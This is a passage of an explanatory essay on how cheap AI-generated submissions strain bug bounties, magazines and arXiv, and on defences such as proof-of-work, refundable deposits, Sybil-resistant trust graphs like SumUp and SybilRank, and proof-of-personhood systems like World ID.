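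Delays grow faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reader and random arrivals, a reader who is busy half the time has an average of one report waiting or in progress. The average rises to nine when the reader is busy 90% of the time, and to 19 at 95%. Once reports arrive faster than the reader can handle them, the backlog grows without limit. A few extra worthless reports can therefore delay a valid one for a long time.

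### The end of curl's bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Curl started one in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programs, and eventually paid roughly \$500 for a low-severity flaw and nearly \$5,000 for a high-severity one. By autumn 2024 it had received 477 reports, of which 73 were vulnerabilities, 92 were ordinary bugs and 311 were neither. Stenberg considered the program a success, but he warned that a long, well-presented false report takes much more work to reject than a crude one.

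Language models made such reports easy to write. By mid-2025, about 20% of submissions were what Stenberg called AI slop, with invented functions and crashes. He suspected that AI had also misled the writers of other poor reports. A sender with a 2% chance of earning the smallest reward would earn \$10 on average from a report that cost a few cents to generate, so by the break-even condition the report was worth sending.

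HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report as invalid. This hardly affected newcomers, who could open another account, and banned users could do the same. Curl also published bad reports and ridiculed their senders. None of this stopped the bad reports, and curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026, after paying more than \$100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

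Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. It can't have been the only cause, because HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase in reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails.

Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the number of reports fell substantially in February. But curl had moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from ending the payments. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, and on March 1 curl returned to HackerOne without bringing back the rewards.

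The reports came back too, but most of them described real problems. When someone asked Stenberg what had changed, he replied, under his username bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By May, the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Removing the reward may have discouraged people gambling on a payout, but it did not keep the number of reports down. Better AI tools are the likelier reason the slop didn't return.

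### Correct reports, still too many

In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. He rejected suggestions to ignore these reports, because that would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. A researcher at Anthropic, using the company's OSS Scanner, reported one of the worst vulnerabilities in years. *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) explains that, under unusual conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file.

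Curl then asked to join the scanning program, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the team confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. So 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were confirmed vulnerabilities. The team had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

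Reporting an ordinary bug as a vulnerability matters because the team handles vulnerabilities first. The security firm Aisle instead sent 160 findings labeled as ordinary bugs, many with proposed fixes. The team could work through them "with no rush" and agreed that most were genuine.

The curl project has since tried to limit its maintainers' workload. In July 2026 it accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. In October it limited each contributor to two open code proposals at a time. Since October 26 it has also handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, which is why serious ones stay private.

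The public reports have attracted volunteers, many of them using AI, and more people contributed code to curl in 2026 than in any earlier year. But somebody also has to review their work. On December 5, 2026, Stenberg reported another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner. The team had put these findings off until after its next release.

People have reasons other than money to send reports. A confirmed vulnerability gets a number in the public CVE catalog, which a researcher can cite as an achievement. When curl refused to assign a number to one report, the person who sent it appealed to MITRE, the organization that settles such disputes. The case began in February 2026, and MITRE sided with curl in June. In November, Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who offers mostly symbolic rewards for finding errors in his books, had temporarily stopped accepting error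 reports because readers could generate them faster than he could check them.

### Clarkesworld and arXiv

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had a similar flood in early 2023, when generated stories were much worse than they are now. It accepted submissions from anyone and paid 12 cents a word, according to Simon Willison's blog, so a 5,000-word story earned \$600. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* reported that the magazine usually caught about ten plagiarized stories a month. That February, its editor, Neil Clarke, banned the senders of 38% of submissions for spam. On February 20, after more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, he closed submissions. They reopened the following month.

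Clarke told Fortune (2023) that the senders had "absolutely no hope" of selling him these stories. Their expected revenue was close to zero, so submitting wasn't worthwhile by the break-even condition. But they were following online advice about making easy money with AI, and people decide whether to submit based on what they think they will earn, which may be far from what they would get. Even someone who wrongly believed that a generated story had a 1% chance of selling would have valued it at \$6.

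In *A Concerning Trend* (2023), Clarke wrote that magazines that were always open to submissions and paid well had been hit hardest. Editors could open only for short periods, invite known authors or block regions that sent a lot of spam, but he worried that this would keep out new and international writers. Detection software missed some generated text and flagged some human writing, and he thought it cost more than short-fiction magazines could afford.

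In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. Language models had made these papers quick to write, and arXiv was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. The rule did not affect papers reporting new research. It saves arXiv's volunteer moderators time by relying on journal and conference reviewers, who also have backlogs.

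### What effort used to show

Before language models, a carefully written submission showed that its author had spent time on it. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is informative when the effort is more worthwhile for a good candidate than for a bad one. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how this signal changed on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short online jobs with a written proposal and a price.

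They studied 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of \$30 to \$250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fit the job, based mainly on whether the applicant had read the description and understood the task. Near-copies of the applicant's other proposals got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising the score by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by \$26. After March 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth about \$15, even though it now spanned more points. The value of each point on the 18-point scale fell by nearly two-thirds, from about \$9 to \$3.

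Employers had good reason to pay less attention to the proposals. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores. After ChatGPT's release, the average job drew 63 applications, up from 29, but the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17.

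Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no useful information in the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, which made up for the weaker hires, so employers lost nothing overall. The later data suggest that proposals still had some value, so the actual effect by 2024 may have been smaller.

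### Charging senders in computing time

If writing a message no longer takes effort, the recipient can require the sender to do some other work. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that every email include the solution to a puzzle calculated from the message, the recipient's address and the date. The sender's computer would need some time to solve the puzzle, but the recipient's could check the answer almost instantly. Someone writing to a friend would barely notice the delay, while a spammer would have to solve a new puzzle for every recipient.

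In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard they would have to be to restrain spammers who used other people's infected computers. They compared both difficulties with a large internet provider's email records and found that either would have stopped many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of mail.

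For example, if each puzzle takes one minute, a spammer with 10,000 infected computers can send 14.4 million messages a day, using electricity that other people pay for. A hotel chain that sends 5,000 booking confirmations a day from one computer would need about three and a half days to solve one day's puzzles.

Puzzles suit bug reports even less, because reports are so expensive to check. Contrast Security's example implies that checking one finding costs \$36. If an hour on one processor core costs five cents, a puzzle would have to keep the core busy for 30 days to cost the sender that much.

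A program that demonstrates the flaw is more useful than a puzzle because it is hard to produce for a flaw that doesn't exist, and a maintainer can run it to see whether the problem is real. Stenberg notes that AI tools now write these programs after a prompt or two, so they no longer show that the sender put in effort, but they are still evidence of the flaw. Curl also runs about 200 automated checks on proposed code before anyone needs to review it. Both methods save reading time without charging the sender, but maintainers still have to judge whether a real bug is serious enough to count as a vulnerability.

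### Refundable deposits

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed attention bonds in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). The recipient sets a deposit that unknown senders must put down, and after reading a message either returns the money or keeps it. Senders usually know more than a filter does about whether their message is worth reading, and the deposit gives them a reason to act on that knowledge.

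They showed that a bond sometimes works better than a perfect filter. A perfect filter blocks every message the recipient would rather not get, even one that is a slight nuisance to the recipient but very valuable to the sender. A bond lets the sender pay the recipient for the nuisance.

Suppose a bounty pays *R* for a valid report and requires a deposit *D*, which it returns only if the report is valid. A sender whose chance of success is *p* can expect to gain

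*pR* − (1 − *p*)*D*

before the cost of writing the report. The table uses curl's old minimum reward of \$500 to compare a careless sender, whose reports are valid 2% of the time, with a careful one at 60%.

| Charge | Careless sender, 2% | Careful sender, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | +\$10.00 | +\$300 |
| \$20 fee, never refunded | −\$10.00 | +\$280 |
| \$20 deposit | −\$9.60 | +\$292 |
| \$50 deposit | −\$39.00 | +\$280 |

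On average, the \$50 deposit costs the careful sender no more than the \$20 fee, but it costs the careless sender two and a half times as much. The careless sender loses money with any deposit above \$10.20, while the careful sender still profits with any deposit below \$750.

The deposit separates the two so well because accepted reports earn a reward. Curl no longer pays one, so with a \$20 deposit the careful sender would lose an average of \$8 per report and might stop helping. The deposit also fails for magazines, because they reject nearly all honest work. If a magazine buys 100 of 12,000 submitted stories at \$600 each, the average honest writer loses money when the deposit is above about \$5.

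Both problems shrink if senders forfeit the deposit only for spam or obvious carelessness, rather than for every rejection. A careful sender who loses \$20 on one report in 50 pays an average of 40 cents per report. But someone has to decide what counts as careless, and whoever keeps the forfeited money gains from a harsh decision. Giving the money to a charity would remove that incentive, but the money would no longer pay for the reading.

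### People who can't pay

A refundable deposit still excludes anyone who doesn't have the money or a way to send it. Twenty dollars is a large sum for a student in a poor country, who may also have no international payment card. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) reported that Clarke rejected submission fees because the magazine would lose too many legitimate authors. Stenberg called a fee "rather hostile" for an open project, even if curl refunded it for proper reports. He also expected trouble with international payments and disputed charges, but did not rule out introducing a fee later.

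A project could reduce the harm by waiving the deposit for people whose earlier reports were valid, or for newcomers whom an established contributor recommends. It could also keep a slower, free queue for people who can't afford the deposit. But if generated reports fill the free queue, the wait may become so long that the option is worthless.

Letting everyone make one free submission would seem fairer to newcomers, but it would require an identity check that can tell whether a new account belongs to a new person. Otherwise, a careless sender could open a new account for each report, as bounty hunters could on HackerOne.

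## Trust graphs that limit fake votes

A trust graph is a network of accounts in which each link records that one party knows, trusts or has paid another. Trust graphs rely on links from honest people being harder to get than accounts. An account costs cents, and its owner can link it to their other accounts at will, but an honest person has to agree to a link. For example, a banned bounty hunter can open another account in minutes but may need months to persuade an established contributor to vouch for it.

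Suppose a social network has a million honest members, and an attacker adds a million false accounts (Sybils) and links them to one another in any pattern. The Sybils connect to the honest members only through attack edges, which are links between an honest member and an account the attacker controls. If the attacker persuades 20 members to accept one link each, there are only 20 attack edges. A voting rule that limits how many votes can pass through each link therefore limits how many Sybil votes count, however many accounts the attacker creates.

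Simply counting endorsements doesn't have this effect, because ten false members can endorse any number of others, as Douceur pointed out.

### Maximum flow

Each link can be treated as a pipe with a fixed capacity. The maximum flow between two accounts is the most that can pass from one to the other at once. A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the two accounts, and the flow can never exceed the total capacity of a cut. The attack edges form a cut between honest members and Sybils. If there are 20 attack edges with a capacity of one vote each, at most 20 fake votes can reach an honest member who is counting votes, whether the attacker has 100 Sybils or a million.

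Other ways of spreading trust through a network limit attackers less. Google's PageRank scores a web page by how often someone clicking links at random would land on it. An attacker can trap this imaginary visitor among pages that link only to each other. Occasionally restarting the visitor from a trusted page helps, but Tran, Min and colleagues note in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009) that an attacker can still multiply a page's score by 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the chance of a restart at each step. If *ε* is 15%, that is nearly seven times.

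### The copying attack

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones that give everybody the same score. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of links, not on who is asking. Traupman explains that if all the accounts swapped names, the reputations would stay the same.

*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the proof with a network of four accounts. The attacker owns account 1, and account 4 has the highest score. The attacker creates copies of accounts 2, 3 and 4 and links them to each other and to account 1 in the same pattern as the originals. The network now has two identical halves joined at account 1.

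Account 4 and its copy are in mirror-image positions, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. If account 4 still ranks above account 1, the attacker's original account, then so does the copy, which also belongs to the attacker. If not, account 1 has caught up with account 4. Either way, the attacker now has an identity that ranks at least as high as account 4, without any new links from honest people.

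Copying a network of a million accounts would cost about €8,000 at the lowest account price the NATO centre found. Attackers may not need to copy the whole network, because according to *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), no symmetric function is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity.

The copying argument fails if scores are measured from a specific account, because the attacker can copy that account but can't make the measurement start from the copy. For example, an observer can score every other account by the maximum flow to it from her own. Any flow from her account to the copied region has to cross the attack edges, so no Sybil can score higher than the combined capacity of those edges. This works only if the observer is honest and the attacker can't raise the capacity of links that honest people control. A site can also publish one ranking for everybody if it starts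 from accounts it has reason to trust.

Maximum flow keeps attackers from raising their own scores, but they can still lower a rival's. Suppose an observer's links to Mallory and Ben have capacities of 3 and 2, and each of them passes the same amount on to Rosa. Rosa's score is 5 and Mallory's is 3. Mallory then splits into two unconnected identities, one that receives the observer's trust and one that holds the link to Rosa. Rosa's score drops to 2, and Mallory's first identity, still at 3, outranks her. Loiseau says maximum flow doesn't protect ranks, and this example supports his claim, although *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes it as protecting both ranks and scores.

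Ranking accounts by their shortest path from the observer avoids the problem. Anyone who ranks above Mallory is closer to the observer, so their shortest path can't run through her. But this method ignores much of the evidence, since an account with one short path ranks as high as an account with 50.

### Counting votes with SumUp

Tran and colleagues used maximum flow to count votes on online content such as news stories and videos. In their system, SumUp, a trusted account called the collector gathers the votes. Each vote travels to the collector along a chain of trust links and uses one unit of capacity on every link it crosses. SumUp counts only as many votes as can reach the collector without exceeding any link's capacity.

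If every link had a capacity of one, the collector could receive only as many votes as it had links. In the YouTube network that the researchers used for testing, half the users had no more than two. Raising every capacity would let in more honest votes, but also more false ones. SumUp therefore raises capacities only near the collector, in four steps:

1. The collector divides a number of tickets, *C*, evenly among its links.
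2. Each account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest evenly among its links to accounts one step farther from the collector.
3. Each link gets a capacity of one plus the number of tickets it carried, except that the collector's own links get only the number of tickets.
4. SumUp finds routes for as many votes as these capacities allow.

The tickets run out a few steps from the collector, and every link beyond that point has a capacity of one.

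Here is a small example with four tickets. The collector links to Ana and Ben. Ana links to Carla, and Ben links to Dan. Carla links to Eva and Finn, who both vote. Dan links to Gita, who votes, and to Mallory, who controls 1,000 Sybils that all vote.

| Link | Tickets | Capacity | Votes carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector to Ana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Collector to Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana to Carla | 1 | 2 | 2 |
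| Ben to Dan | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Carla to Eva | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla to Finn | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan to Gita | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan to Mallory (attack edge) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The collector receives three honest votes and one false one. A plain count would have included three honest votes and 1,000 false ones. If Mallory created another million Sybils, the collector would still receive only one false vote.

With eight tickets, however, one would reach the attack edge and raise its capacity to two, so a second false vote would get through. The number of tickets should therefore be close to the number of honest voters, which SumUp doesn't know in advance. It starts with 100 tickets and keeps doubling the number while the votes it collects exceed half the tickets. This approach works on large sites because only a small share of users vote on any one item. On the news site Digg, 99% of popular articles had fewer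 than 4,000 votes, or about 1% of active users.

If attack edges are scattered at random among *n* users, the chance that tickets reach any of them is less than the number of attack edges times *C*/*n*. With 100 attack edges, 1,000 tickets and a million users, the chance is below 10%. But attackers who know who the collector is can befriend people near the collector instead. Letting each user act as their own collector makes this harder, because an attacker who gets close to one collector is still far from most of the others.

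### How well SumUp worked in tests

Tran and colleagues simulated attacks with 100 attack edges on the networks of YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network of three million users. SumUp let through about one false vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of honest users voted. It counted more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted, and more than 80% when a tenth did.

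An earlier system, SybilLimit, uses the trust graph to decide which accounts to admit. In a network of a million users, it admits 10 to 30 Sybils per attack edge, and each can vote on everything. An attacker with 100 attack edges would get 1,000 to 3,000 false votes on each item, compared with about 100 under SumUp. SumUp does better because it limits the votes on each item according to how many people vote on it, whereas SybilLimit has to admit nearly all honest users whether they vote or not.

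A hundred false votes can still decide a close contest, and the attacker can cast them on every item. SumUp therefore lets the collector report votes that turn out to be malicious, such as votes promoting a virus. It penalizes every link on the route those votes took, and eventually removes links with high penalties. Penalizing only the voter would be useless, because the attacker could easily create another Sybil.

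In a worst-case test, one of the collector's four links was an attack edge. The attacker got 800 votes on the first item and outvoted 400 honest voters. After one round of feedback, the attacker's limit fell to 97 votes, and after 12 rounds SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges. But each round of feedback required someone to recognize the false votes, which is easier when the promoted item is a virus than when it is a mediocre restaurant.

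The researchers also applied SumUp to real votes on Digg, with the site's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. They expected it to count at least 90% of the votes on an honest article, but for 800 popular articles it counted less than half. They examined 30 of these by hand and found signs of manipulation in 15, such as many voters who had registered the day the article appeared. In one of the clearer cases, one voter had links to about 30 accounts with similar names, all created that day. These signs are only suggestive, since a popular story can also bring in real newcomers.

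### Keeping accounts of work

Some systems need a score that goes down as well as up. In a file-sharing network, users should upload roughly as much as they download, so each user's software tallies what others have contributed and serves the biggest contributors first. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, showed that such tallies are harder to protect than reputations. A file-sharer can use a Sybil's good score to download files and then abandon it, whereas a website owner has little use for the ranks of the false sites that link to the real one.

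Suppose Mallory has uploaded ten units to Ivan, so his software gives some weight to her reports about others. She creates a Sybil and reports that it uploaded ten units to her. Ivan has no record of the Sybil, but her report raises its score, and he lets it download. When the Sybil has used up its score, she creates another and makes the same report.

Seuken and Parkes proved that an attack like this exists for every scoring rule that meets four conditions:

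- Accounts that have exchanged no work don't affect anyone's score.
- Apart from Ivan's own account, the names of accounts don't matter.
- A single favorable report can sometimes raise a stranger's score.
- Nobody gains by lying about their own uploads and downloads.

An earlier mechanism shows why the last condition doesn't prevent the attack. In *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems*, Seuken, Tang and Parkes (2010) found that a user of a system called BarterCast could raise a score from 0 to 30 just by claiming uploads to three other people. Their solution, Drop-Edge, ignores reports from anyone currently asking for a download. Mallory gets around this by having the Sybil ask while she makes the report.

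Stannat and colleagues found a mistake in the impossibility proof. Seuken and Parkes had not counted the ten units that Mallory first had to upload to Ivan. If she gets ten units back through one Sybil, she has gained nothing. Her gain can grow without limit only if she can repeat the attack, so Stannat and colleagues added the condition that creating another Sybil must not lower the scores of the existing ones. With that condition, the impossibility result holds.

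Scores based on maximum flow have this weakness. Mallory's ten units limit each Sybil to a score of ten, but Ivan calculates each score separately, so 100 Sybils can have a combined score of 1,000. SumUp avoids this problem because all the votes share the capacity of the same links. An accounting system could also make all the Sybils behind Mallory share her ten units. Some scores based on random walks already do this, but they also give less credit to honest users who happen to share a connection.

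Seuken and Parkes suggested another partial defense: calculate each score many times, leaving out each possible group of up to *K* accounts in turn, and use the lowest result. This prevents unlimited gains from attacks with *K* or fewer Sybils. It might help where each identity needs its own internet address and a third address is expensive. But an honest user then needs favorable reports from more than *K* people, and in a large network few pairs of strangers have that many contacts in common.

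### Tuenti and Renren

The guarantees all depend on attackers having few attack edges, and evidence from two social networks suggests that this holds for some attackers but not others. SybilRank, which Qiang Cao, Michael Sirivianos and colleagues presented in 2012, starts short random walks from accounts known to be honest. It ranks each account by how often the walks reach it, adjusted for its number of links. When attack edges are few, short walks seldom cross them, so Sybils should rank at the bottom.

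At the Spanish social network Tuenti, about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with only about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user reports. Inspecting the lowest-ranked accounts would therefore take staff much less work for each fake found, but these figures don't show how many fake accounts had enough real friends to rank higher.

Zhi Yang, Christo Wilson and colleagues found many accounts of that kind on the Chinese social network Renren. In 2011 they reported on more than 100,000 fake accounts that their own detectors had caught and another 560,000 that Renren had caught. Very few had links to other fake accounts, and most of those links seemed accidental. The fakes had made friends with ordinary users, so they did not form the tight clusters that the theory assumes.

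If 1,000 fake accounts each have five real friends and no links to each other, there are 5,000 attack edges. A limit of one false vote per attack edge permits 5,000 votes, more than the 1,000 accounts can cast. No narrow cut separates the fake accounts from the real ones, because every link the fakes have is an attack edge. Attackers still need at least one real friend for each vote, but that is little protection on a site where people readily accept requests from strangers.

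### What an attack edge costs

In the break-even condition, a trust graph adds the price of an attack edge to the set-up cost, *c*, of every fake account meant to have any influence. That price depends on what a link represents. Tran and colleagues assumed that links require both users' consent and usually reflect a relationship outside the internet, but people could follow someone on Digg without either. Payments are harder to fake. *Anduin* (2026) applies maximum flow to payments between AI agents, which limits the trust a seller can receive to the amount the buyer has paid to sellers it already knows.

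Language models could make attack edges cheaper wherever a friendly conversation is enough to get one. Suppose one stranger in five accepts a link after a short chat. If a hired worker spends three minutes on each stranger and earns \$4 an hour, an attack edge costs \$1. If a language model can hold the same chat for a cent, an edge costs five cents. The price of 1,000 false votes under SumUp then falls from \$1,000 to \$50. The proofs would still hold, but an attacker could cheaply raise the limit they guarantee by getting more attack edges.

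These prices are invented, and the acceptance rate might fall if people became warier of strangers. But the cost of conversation is clearly falling, and the newer fake accounts that Cyabra found already comment on other people's posts, which may be a good way to start getting trust links. A site can slow this down by limiting how many requests an account may send each day, or by counting only links that have lasted for months. Fake accounts can also keep links for months, so a waiting period helps mainly if the site detects some of the fakes in the meantime.

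Attackers can also buy or hijack an established account, which comes with its owner's friends. SumUp limits the damage by trying to use at most three incoming links per account. A stolen account with 500 friends would provide about three attack edges instead of 500. In the tests, this pruning hardly affected honest votes, because an honest user needs only one open route to cast one vote.

Trust graphs can also exclude honest newcomers. Of the three million accounts in the Digg data, only 16% belonged to the main connected part of the network. Most of the rest had no followers, so SumUp had no path for counting their votes. These accounts cast only about 12% of all votes, so ignoring them changed few totals but excluded many people. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a result by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that some distrust of newcomers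 is unavoidable when identities are easy to replace. A site that fully trusted newcomers would also trust every banned user who returned under a new name.

The same paper cites work by Grant Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of a network defeat methods that look for narrow cuts. Honest people at the edge also have few links to the center. A village whose residents mostly know each other, or a group of recent immigrants who write in their own language, may have only a handful of links to the rest of a social network. A method that looks only at links can't reliably tell such a community from a cluster of Sybils, so a method strict enough to exclude the Sybils may also exclude the community.

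## World ID and other proofs of personhood

A close-knit village can look like a cluster of Sybils in a trust graph, because the graph records only the links between accounts, not who is behind them. A proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. A site that allows one account per credential doesn't need any information about its users' friends.

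A proof-of-personhood credential should be limited to one per person, should not let websites track its holder across sites, and should be hard to transfer. The last two requirements conflict, because a site that can't recognize the holder can't easily notice when someone else starts using the credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that limits based on such credentials work only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials and AI agents can't generate them.

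### How World ID works

World ID comes from World, a project formerly called Worldcoin and led by Alex Blania and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It works in five steps:

1. A metal device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts their pattern into an iris code.
2. Several computers jointly compare the encrypted code with the codes of everyone already enrolled.
3. If nothing matches, the person's phone receives a credential, which includes a secret number.
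4. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a verified person's secret without revealing the secret.
5. The phone also sends a code specific to that website, which the site uses to block a second account.

The second step uses multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the underlying data. The process reveals only whether there is a match, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the software company Nethermind and universities in Germany, South Korea and California among the outside organizations involved. The system can make 50 million comparisons a second, so checking one newcomer against 18 million people takes about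 a third of a second.

Accuracy is harder to maintain than speed as enrollment grows. Suppose the codes of two different people match by mistake once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly reject 1.8% of newcomers as duplicates. With a billion enrolled, which is World's goal, it would reject 63%. A stricter matching test would wrongly reject fewer newcomers, but it would also let more people enroll twice.

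Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals*, which documents an earlier version, gives the rule for the website code, called a nullifier:

nullifier = hash(phone's secret, website and action)

A hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it from the result. If Ana registers twice with a dating app, the app gets the same code both times and rejects the second account. A ticket shop gets an unrelated code from her, so the two companies can't use their codes to tell that they share a customer.

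World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced lasting codes with single-use ones and let users replace their cryptographic keys, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Any such design must still produce the same value when one person registers twice, or a site couldn't refuse the second account.

### Users and services

World counted about 17.9 million sign-ups in April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). An American website that required an Orb scan would therefore shut out more than 99% of the US population.

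The number of World ID holders can be much higher than the number of people verified. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that World claimed 26.1 million IDs in April 2025 but had verified only 12.35 million people. In October 2026 World released a separate ID app in more than 150 countries. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the app also offers a quick phone check and proofs of age or nationality, but only an Orb scan counts as proof of a unique human.

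Zoom and DocuSign integrated World ID in April 2026. Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, and the investment firm VanEck was testing an Orb for its own employees. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World added tools for banks in October.

Governments have also resisted World. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reported that Kenya had suspended the project and several other countries were investigating it. Critics said it was in effect bribing people to hand over sensitive biometric data in exchange for small amounts of its cryptocurrency. *Paying for Iris Scans*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that consent means little when people need the money. It quotes a worker at a Nairobi bus terminal who said "Right now life isn't easy" and had heard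 there was money to be made at the Orb booth.

### Government identity and personhood credentials

Governments already keep records meant to list each person once. European Union law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, with identification data unique to each person within that state. A website could request data directly from the wallet, but it would have to register first and could recognize the same credential on a later visit.

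*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes putting one registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. The browser creates random numbers and disguises them, the issuer checks the wallet and signs the disguised numbers, and the browser removes the disguise. Each signed number is a token that can open one session on a website. The website can verify the signature, but the issuer can't recognize the token even if the website shows the token to the issuer.

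The issuer gives each pseudonym, a made-up name that the wallet generates, a fixed number of tokens per period. This does not yet limit how many tokens each person can get, because the current wallet design lets a user delete a pseudonym and get another. A user could repeat this to collect any number of tokens with one identity document.

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described the general idea in 2024 as "personhood credentials". Their proposal limits each eligible person to one credential per issuer but doesn't specify who the issuers should be.

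| | World ID | EU wallet with tokens | Personhood credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of uniqueness | Iris scan | State identity records | Depends on the issuer |
| Issuer | One private operator | States, plus a token issuer | Any trusted organization |
| Intended limit | One credential per person | Fixed number of tokens per person | One credential per person per issuer |
| Status | About 18 million verified | Wallets due, token system proposed | Proposal |

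### Credentials for sale

An iris scan shows that a person was present at enrollment, but somebody else may end up with the credential. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reported that in May 2023, before World had launched its cryptocurrency, credentials were on sale for as little as \$30. In a statement quoted by Cryptonewz (2023), World said that recruiters had given people incentives to sign up for IDs that went to a third party's app. The scans in such cases were genuine, so checking them for uniqueness could not reveal that somebody else held the ID.

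Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described offers of scans from Cambodia for under \$30, but it was unclear whether the scans were real or had worked. World acknowledged several hundred cases of fraud. In Singapore, a recruiter directed migrant workers queuing at an Orb. According to The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*, one of them told reporters that each worker received about \$45 in cash, presumably Singapore dollars, after handing over control.

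Much of this demand came from World's own sign-up bonus. In Berlin, a group paid refugees, homeless people and people with addictions to enroll and hand over their tokens, making nearly \$700,000, according to Sherwood News' *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto*. The bonus was ten tokens, worth about \$110 at their peak in March 2024. Even at that price, the group would have needed more than 6,000 recruits to make that much from bonuses alone. Credential prices from these years are therefore an uncertain guide to what someone would pay just to open a fake account.

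Idena, a proof-of-personhood system, tested all its members at the same time so that nobody could take the test for two accounts. Pool operators got around this by running other people's accounts, at best paying the owners for the use of their keys. According to research that Porcelli cites, 23 operators controlled roughly 40% or more of all accounts by May 2022, even though each account could have had a real person behind it.

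### What a bought credential costs an attacker

A \$30 credential costs more than 100 times as much as the average phone verification in the United States. The invented identity from the break-even example, which earns 40 cents a day after running costs, would take 75 days to earn that back. It would break even at a daily removal rate of 1.3%, compared with 8% when setting up an account cost \$5.

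The attacker can reduce the cost per account by using one credential on many sites. A \$30 credential used on ten sites costs \$3 per account, which raises the break-even removal rate to 13%. Unlinkability helps the attacker because a site that bans the account can't tell the other nine which credential to reject. But the ban is harder than usual to evade on the site that imposes it, since returning requires another person's credential.

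More lucrative fraud can cover the price of credentials more easily. By the earlier estimate, each of Michael Smith's bot accounts made 67 cents a day after his two main expenses. Credentials for 1,040 accounts at \$30 each would have cost him \$31,200. He would have earned that back in 45 days, and his scheme lasted seven years.

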